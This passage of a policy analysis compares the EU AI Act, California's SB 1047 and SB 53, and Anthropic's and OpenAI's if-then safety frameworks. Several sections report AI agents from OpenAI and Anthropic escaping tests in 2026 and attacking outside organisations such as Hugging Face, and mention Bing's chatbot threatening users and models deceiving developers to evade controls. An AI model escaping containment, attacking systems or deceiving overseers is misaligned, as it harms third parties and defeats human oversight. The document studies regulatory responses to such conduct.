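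The test is easy to apply and catches expensive changes, but it misses cheap ones that matter. Removing the safety training from an open-weight model can cost a few hundred dollars, far below any such threshold. The Commission could fix this within months by adding a test of what the modified model can do. That test would not cover the automation firm, which has not changed the model at all. Its product is an AI system, and the Act's heavier duties apply to systems only in the listed high-risk uses. Covering a dangerous team of agents would probably require amending the Act.

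### The critics: too early and aimed at the wrong objects

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that the Act's drafters repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. They first focused on deployed systems, just before general-purpose models took over. They then added computing thresholds and duties that apply before release, just before developers shifted towards extra computing at the time of use and continual updates. Leicht sees the Code of Practice as a repair. CFG worries that such a law could lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI develops, and points out that defence and most of the disruption to jobs fall outside the Act.

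In 2026 the Act's critics gained a stronger example than any they had in 2025. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations while the companies were testing the agents. The Act mostly excludes such testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares (2026) interviewed for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on sale.

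The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes a Commission spokesman saying that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the rules don't cover the testing phase.

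The Commission has a reasonable argument. An agent that has escaped onto the live internet closely resembles testing in real-world conditions. The companies also had other models on the market, and a failure to foresee such an escape could show that their risk assessments were poor. But a court would have to agree, which could take years. Legislators had also just finished amending the Act when the gap became obvious. The Omnibus text is dated 8 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face later that month.

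This evidence is a stronger argument against the Act's scope than against its timing. A law drafted in 2025 might easily have included the same exemption, since hardly anyone wants to regulate ordinary research. Leicht also supports early rules on transparency, whistleblowing and outside evaluation. The Act's chapter on models overlaps considerably with that list, so his objection applies best to the high-risk rules and the fixed thresholds.

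### The defenders: powers that take years to create

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* that "Europe anticipated this development". Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model or have it recalled, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American disclosure laws such as California's give officials much less power.

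The dates support Virkkunen. If the EU had proposed its first AI law in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and taken as long as it did with the Act, the enforcement powers would have come into force in October 2031. Even at the speed of the Omnibus, they would have come into force in March 2027, and nobody would yet have been trained to use them.

However, the Act's defenders sometimes credit it with too much. The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before Parliament and the member states had adopted the law. The Office could have gained staff and expertise without any high-risk rules, but the legal right to demand documents and withdraw models had to come from legislation.

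### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

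OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 6 November it asked further questions about the summer's incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the topics: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

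On 4 December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

The AI Office took 16 weeks after gaining its powers to get the answers it needed about incidents that were already public. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it nearly doubles in that time. But writing a law takes far longer, and these were the office's first cases.

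The Act has done less well at getting evidence to the regulator sooner. Companies must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen says they have sent reports. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admits that her officials learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Soares writes that the Commission has also acknowledged OpenAI's failure to report an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The duty to report already applied then, but breaches could not be punished until three months later. The one-year gap between duty and enforcement was meant to give companies time to adjust, and the first escapes happened during that year.

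Insiders now have a better way to warn the office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel that lets employees and contractors report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The public complaint tool is less useful here because it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models.

A right to inspect models is also of little use without access to them and staff to inspect them. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36. An open letter summarised by Uuk criticises the most demanding duties for still relying on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those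 claims.

### Why the high-risk rules moved

The official reason for the postponement is that the EU was not ready. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), attributes this to late technical standards, which are supposed to explain how companies can comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that member states were slow to set up national authorities. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight member states had told the Commission of their contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

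The EU also faced considerable pressure to change the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Lewis Silkin lists a lighter regulatory burden among the aims of the Omnibus, and NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* describes the Omnibus as part of a broader shift in EU policy. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

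Both explanations predict a delay, so telling them apart requires looking at the details. Some details suggest learning. The duties on models started on time, although they fall mostly on American companies, and the Omnibus tightened other rules and expanded the AI Office's role. Pure deference to industry would not have produced that mixture. But the delay also covers duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell workers that it is using a high-risk system. If missing standards were the only problem, those duties could have started in August 2026.

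Even by its own account, the EU learned only how much time it needed to prepare. Its stated reasons for revising the law did not include evidence that recruitment or credit software was less harmful than it had feared. Adjusting to a missed deadline is sensible, but it is different from responding to new evidence about a risk.

The Commission had originally proposed that the high-risk duties start once it confirmed that the standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators dropped this condition and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) explains, made the dates fixed. The condition would have let the rules start sooner if the standards were ready early. It would also have left companies unsure when to prepare, and some of the companies that help write the standards would have gained from finishing them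 late.

The postponement also cannot be fully reversed. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities face stricter rules. A recruitment system that goes on sale in early 2027 could therefore remain exempt unless its design changes significantly. The harm may still be tolerable, because discrimination law continues to apply. The same delay would be much harder to justify for a model that could attack infrastructure.

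How the EU uses the extra time will be better evidence of its motives than the recitals. One good early sign, reported by Uuk, is that the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2027. The official explanation will look right if the standards and national authorities are ready by then and the duties start on schedule. But if everything is ready and the EU postpones the duties again, pressure will be the only plausible explanation.

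## California: from a vetoed safety bill to a disclosure law

California's legislature passed a strict bill on frontier models in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year after the veto, he signed a milder law that mainly requires developers to disclose how they address risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state, so either measure would cover most frontier AI development in the United States.

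### What the vetoed bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, SB 1047. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The "critical harms" listed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) include mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Critics of the bill often argued that the law should deal only with risks that AI adds, and this exclusion already reflected that principle.

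Most of the bill's duties were process regulation. It required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down completely. It also required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, and to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident could be a model acting on its own or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

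The bill also contained substantive regulation. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The Attorney General could sue over violations. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good the developer's safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' plans.

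If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages or a court order, so the state could go to court before a disaster happened.

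### Newsom's objections

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he thought a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on how people would use a model, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

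The objection about small models is a reason to broaden the bill, but the veto left models of every size without these rules. The governor's point about use applies to software that screens job applicants, where the danger depends on the setting. It applies less well to weapons and cyberattacks, since someone can misuse the same general-purpose model from anywhere.

The demand for evidence was harder to answer because nobody had yet seen an AI-enabled catastrophe and there was little research on how close one might be. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto an unnecessary gamble.

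### DeepSeek and the $100 million threshold

Within a few months, a Chinese company gave some support to Newsom's objection about size. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many benchmarks. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time. At its assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to

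2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million,

about an eighteenth of SB 1047's threshold. V3 also fell short on operations. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters active at a time (37 billion) and by the number of words or word fragments in the training data (14.8 trillion). The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth of the limit.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run, though many people took it to be the cost of creating a leading model. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries. If a developer spends $40 million on experiments, $60 million on staff and $6 million on the final run, the model costs $106 million to develop.

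The smaller figure was the relevant one for SB 1047, though, because the bill counted only the computing power used to train the model, at market prices. This developer would therefore have been exempt. The cost of the final run also matters for imitators, who can skip many of the experiments once somebody has published a working method.

The bill could have adapted to part of this change. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency would have reset the number of operations above which a model could be covered. But a model also had to exceed the $100 million limit, which the agency could not change and the bill adjusted only for inflation. Even if the agency had foreseen DeepSeek, covering it would have required a new law.

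### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Like Newsom, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called for evidence in 2024. They argued that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that require a major commitment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting that evidence at all.

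They point out that companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A record of success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record. Koh and Sanguanmoo's "weak optimism" is much the same mistake.

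Casper and colleagues base their answer on the difference between substantive and process regulation. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules early, because such rules are most useful when governments know little.

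They also draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

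These precedents show that an industry can call for evidence in order to stall, but many people who call for evidence are not stalling. Tobacco and oil companies kept evidence of harm from the public, whereas AI developers have published many warnings about their own models. Casper and colleagues do point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the ties don't make its argument wrong.

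The paper lists 15 process rules that a government could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. Among them are:

- registration of frontier models with the government, including models that the developer never releases
- risk assessments by independent outsiders
- records of computing resources and of procedures for shutting a model down
- incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
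- a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors

Lawyers often warn companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the document in court. SB 1047 would have addressed this perverse incentive by giving courts the power to compare developers' documents. If the law requires the documents and a judge can compare them, a developer that has ignored a danger its competitors recorded looks careless. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues credited the United States with only one of the 15 measures, a government institute for AI.

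They are too quick to dismiss the drawbacks of thresholds based on computing power or money. They argue that, for process rules, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork for companies covered by mistake. DeepSeek illustrates the opposite error, in which a capable model escapes the rules. Officials who rely on the filings could then get a misleading picture of the frontier.

### What the governor's experts recommended

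In the month of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to help the state develop an approach to AI. Their group published its advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

The group endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, security and testing. In a 2024 index of what major developers disclose, the average score was 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. The group also recommended that the state collect reports of harm from models already in use, and that whistleblowers and outsiders who test models have legal protection. It thought that any thresholds should be easy to update and that regulators should be able to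 replace the measure itself as well as the number, a standard the $100 million test in SB 1047 would not have met.

Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. They noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. This broad definition removes much of their disagreement with Casper and colleagues. Both groups want policy to speed up the production of evidence, and both recommend outside assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Both also cite tobacco and fossil fuels, though Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

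The remaining dispute is over substantive rules. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wanted a high standard of evidence for heavy commitments, while Casper and colleagues treat limited evidence as one consideration among several. A legislature could adopt nearly all of the process rules without settling that dispute.

The evidence had also changed since the veto. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues saw more signs than in their March draft that models could help novices with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI expected its models to cross its threshold for helping novices create known biological threats "in the near future". Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

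Most of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, and the laboratory trial that began later that month found no clear benefit for beginners. So whether Newsom's evidence arrived within nine months depends on how much weight a developer's warning about its own model deserves.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Before they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results, as the National Law Review explains.

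According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no standard for the commitments developers must make in these documents. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, so its published commitments are binding. The developer can still change them if it publishes major changes within 30 days.

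Large developers must also tell the state about risks from models they use internally. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page by the state's emergency office (Cal OES), says they must send the office a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This may be the law's most valuable provision, because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen.

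The table compares the two bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to carry it out | No such duty |
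| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changes to the compute threshold | A state agency could make them | Legislators must make them |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering models based on their size, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3 would fall below that threshold. SB 53 is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, because state officials can only advise legislators to change its scope.

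The whistleblower protection applies to employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company is breaking the law or endangering public safety. Late amendments weakened it by narrowing who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). SB 1047 would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

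### When the state laws take effect

Other states followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers publish safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 in Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028.

In 2026 California passed two narrower laws, SB 1119 on children's safety with companion chatbots and SB 867 on toys that contain chatbots. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes both as recently enacted but not yet in effect.

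| Measure | Start |
|---|---|
| California SB 53: frameworks, model reports, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: safety plans, incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 and SB 867: children's chatbots and toys | 1 January 2027, the default date for California laws passed in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315: independent audits | 2028 |

A cautious start can delay audits by years. The vetoed bill would have required them in California two years before Illinois. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give what a California State Assembly analysis called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. That is a fair concern, but firms have little reason to train auditors if no law requires an audit.

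### What disclosure had revealed by December 2026

The public can read the companies' frameworks and model reports, but the incident reports go to the state. ZwillGen notes that the emergency office must produce anonymised summaries of them only from 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General's summaries of whistleblower reports also start, so no official count of incidents was due by December 2026. Early that year, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the office had not yet released the reporting system and gave developers contact details instead.

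The public learned of the year's best-known incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test, because both companies disclosed it themselves. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Wiener called this gap a mistake.

The reason is probably the definition of a critical safety incident. As Goodwin (2025) summarises it, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

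SB 53 leaves out many near misses, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to produce early evidence. Near misses are especially useful for sequential adaptation because they provide evidence before harm occurs. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, since the models acted on their own and the controls failed. But it would not have forbidden the test, because its ban on dangerous uses exempted training and reasonable evaluation.

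California responded largely with older powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI in early October. On 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

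The state sued about four months after the attack without passing a new law. That supports Rinehart's point that existing law still works while legislators wait, though the suit came after the harm and may take years. The suit could also test Casper and colleagues' idea about documents. OpenAI's own records will help Bonta if they show that staff saw the danger and went ahead, but if the company wrote little down, the case for compulsory records becomes stronger.

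None of this has yet produced a further rule on frontier models that anyone can trace to an SB 53 filing. The two new chatbot laws deal with different problems. The clearest proposal came from OpenAI. Prompted by the attack, it asked California on 22 August to strengthen SB 53. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get around other organisations' security controls, and wants cybersecurity duties to cover the whole development process. OpenAI had already tightened its own monitoring, so such a rule might cost its competitors more than it costs OpenAI, but it would still close a real gap.

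The lack of a new rule is weak evidence against disclosure, because the law has been in force less than a year and the first summaries are not yet due. The time it takes to correct the law is more worrying. OpenAI made its request nine days before the deadline for passing bills in 2026. A bill from the next session would normally take effect in January 2028, nearly 18 months after the attack, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

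### When disclosure is not enough

Disclosing a risk does not prevent it. SB 53 can shorten E, the time until there is enough evidence, but it does little to shorten L, the time needed to respond. If a quarterly summary described an alarming model, the emergency office would have no power under SB 53 to make the developer stop using it. The EU's AI Office can at least restrict a model on the market.

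The first section's example puts rough numbers on this. There, committing now costs 10 and waiting costs 20 − 18q on average, where q is the chance that a late response is still in time. Suppose a disclosure law costs 1. It pays for itself if it raises q by about 0.06, since 18 × 0.06 is slightly more than 1. To be better than committing now, it has to bring q above about 0.61:

1 + 20 − 18q < 10, so q > 11/18.

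Casper and colleagues can therefore be right that disclosure is nearly always worth having, even if the critics are right that it may be a poor substitute for stronger rules. If q starts at 0.3 and disclosure raises it to 0.4, the expected loss falls from 14.6 to 13.8, still well above 10. Disclosure alone is the best choice only if the law is very informative or the legislature acts unusually quickly.

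One way to improve those odds is to decide in advance what action a disclosure will lead to. Commenting on the calls for evidence that followed SB 1047, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recommended if-then commitments. It wanted a legal framework for them in place before any model met a trigger, but thought nobody yet knew enough to write specific triggers into law. As a compromise, it favored requiring companies to write and keep their own commitments, which is roughly what SB 53 now does for the largest developers.

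## AI companies' if-then safety commitments

SB 53 relies on safety promises that companies write for themselves. Anthropic published the first framework of such promises in September 2023, before any law required one. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Most of these frameworks are based on if-then commitments. The developer tests new models for a named dangerous capability. If it finds that capability, it must apply a safeguard it chose beforehand, such as a filter, tighter security or a halt to training.

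If-then commitments are attractive because their expected loss is low. In the first section's example, committing now means a loss of 10, while the danger has a probability of 0.2 and would cause a loss of 100. A perfect if-then commitment has an expected loss of only 2 (0.2 × 10), because the developer loses the 10 only when the danger is real. But a perfect commitment requires a test that is never wrong, a safeguard that is ready when needed, and a company that keeps its word even when competitors gain from it.

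### The case for a rough first version

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should adopt if-then commitments before anyone can justify them properly. Nuclear regulators calculate the probability of specific accidents, and drug companies measure effects they have defined in advance. Nobody can do the same for AI-assisted weapons, because there are no past cases to count and the AI systems that cause most concern don't exist yet. Mature methods for assessing these risks could take decades to develop. Waiting for them would mean either stopping AI development for that long or continuing it without safeguards.

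Karnofsky's alternative comes from the software industry, where a company releases a rough product, learns from its faults and improves it. The early policies fit this description, as Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory" and OpenAI labelled its own "Beta". Karnofsky advised critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions they left open.

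He accepted that legislatures can't work this way, since every amendment starts a new political fight. Governments could instead require companies to publish safety practices with certain features, such as outside audits, and let the companies decide the details. California did roughly this but didn't require the audits.

Karnofsky had helped METR design the first if-then policies. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company full time the following month. These ties are a reason for caution, but his argument includes a prediction that the policies will improve with use, which can be tested against Anthropic's record.

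### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 covered any model that met either of two conditions:

- It substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks.
- It succeeded at least half the time on tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

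Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this promise perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It had not defined safety level 4, but promised to do so before training a level 3 model. It also wrote that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because other companies had dangerous models.

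The promise had an exception from the start. As Williams and Freund point out, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to say that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

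### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold for them. Its policy at the time required these safeguards unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block help with weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. To stop anyone from stealing the model's parameters, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The limit helps because a frontier model's parameters fill a very large file. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to copy out, which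 gives the company time to notice.

Anthropic had listed these safeguards as in preparation in September 2023, 20 months earlier. At the four-month rate, METR's time horizon doubles five times in that period. Not all of that time was spent on the safeguards, but a company that started work only after worrying test results would have had to hold the model back for months or release it unprotected. An if-then commitment therefore saves less effort than it appears to, because the developer has to do much of the work on safeguards before it knows whether they will be needed.

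Anthropic's policy seems to have changed what the company did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models as hard to jailbreak, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure that it was worth all the effort.

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely complained in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had not defined level 4 in the detail it had promised in its 2023 policy. The company replied that later versions of the policy had replaced that promise. Anthropic had followed its procedure for changing the rule, but few outsiders had noticed that the promise was gone.

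### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Nine months later, Anthropic still could not tell whether its models had passed the biology threshold. The laboratory trial with beginners, which it had supported, did not settle the question. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of the policy in February, it called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. This evidence was too weak to persuade competitors or governments to act.

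Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND study's description of security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps its level 3 safeguards. It promises to delay development only in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one:

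- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Several companies could instead be close together, with at least one of them careless. This is at least as likely as either situation on the list, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case.

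It may also be hard to tell when a model has reached that level. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but this doesn't establish whether a model has reached the threshold, because METR compared the recent pace with that of 2024 and 2025, and the threshold is based mostly on earlier years.

In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a model at that advanced level and leaves out important information.

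Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. But they note that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if other companies were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if other companies strengthen theirs. They also think a pause would have been a more convincing warning than a report. They worry that other companies will copy the looser promise but not the reports, which still depend mostly on what Anthropic says about itself.

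They also mention that version 3 no longer refers to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. If-then commitments offer little protection against dangers they don't cover, and within months of this change, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside organisations during tests.

### Pressure to find a model safe

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues in his defence of it that the old rule had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. The rule was supposed to produce honest warnings, but it gave the company a reason to avoid them, because declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds would require it to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

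The first section's example can show why a cautious trigger worked for filters but not for a pause. Suppose a response costs c. Let q be the chance that it is in place when the danger is real, and f the chance of a false alarm when it is not. The expected cost is

0.2 × [qc + 100(1 − q)] + 0.8 × fc.

A cautious developer, which responds unless tests rule out the danger, might have q = 0.95 and f = 0.5. A strict developer, which responds only when tests prove the danger, might have q = 0.5 and f = 0.05.

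| Policy | Filters (c = 10) | Pause (c = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Respond at once, without testing | 10 | 50 |
| Respond unless tests rule the danger out | 6.9 | 30.5 |
| Respond only when tests prove the danger | 11.4 | 17 |
| Never respond | 20 | 20 |

The cautious trigger is the best policy for filters, because they impose so little burden that many false alarms are tolerable. For a pause, the cautious trigger is worse than never responding. With perfect tests, a pause would bring an average loss of only 10, so better measurement would most help the burdensome commitments that companies are now dropping.

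The figures are invented, and a critic of Anthropic could fairly object that a catastrophe is far worse than 100. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the expected loss is 39.5 with the cautious pause and 200 with no response. Pausing would still be better than doing nothing even if it removed only about 16% of the danger. The dispute is then about how much danger one company can remove by pausing. Anthropic argues that a pause could add to the danger, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is plausible when competitors are close behind, but a company in a race also has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

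### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

In its initial framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the risk was medium or below, and could continue to develop one only if the risk was high or below.

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* and kept only two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release models that reach either level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis published on LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response at that level. Until it did, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development. OpenAI also stopped treating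 mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools. Like Anthropic two months before, the company acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. By the end of the year, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, as it explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience*.

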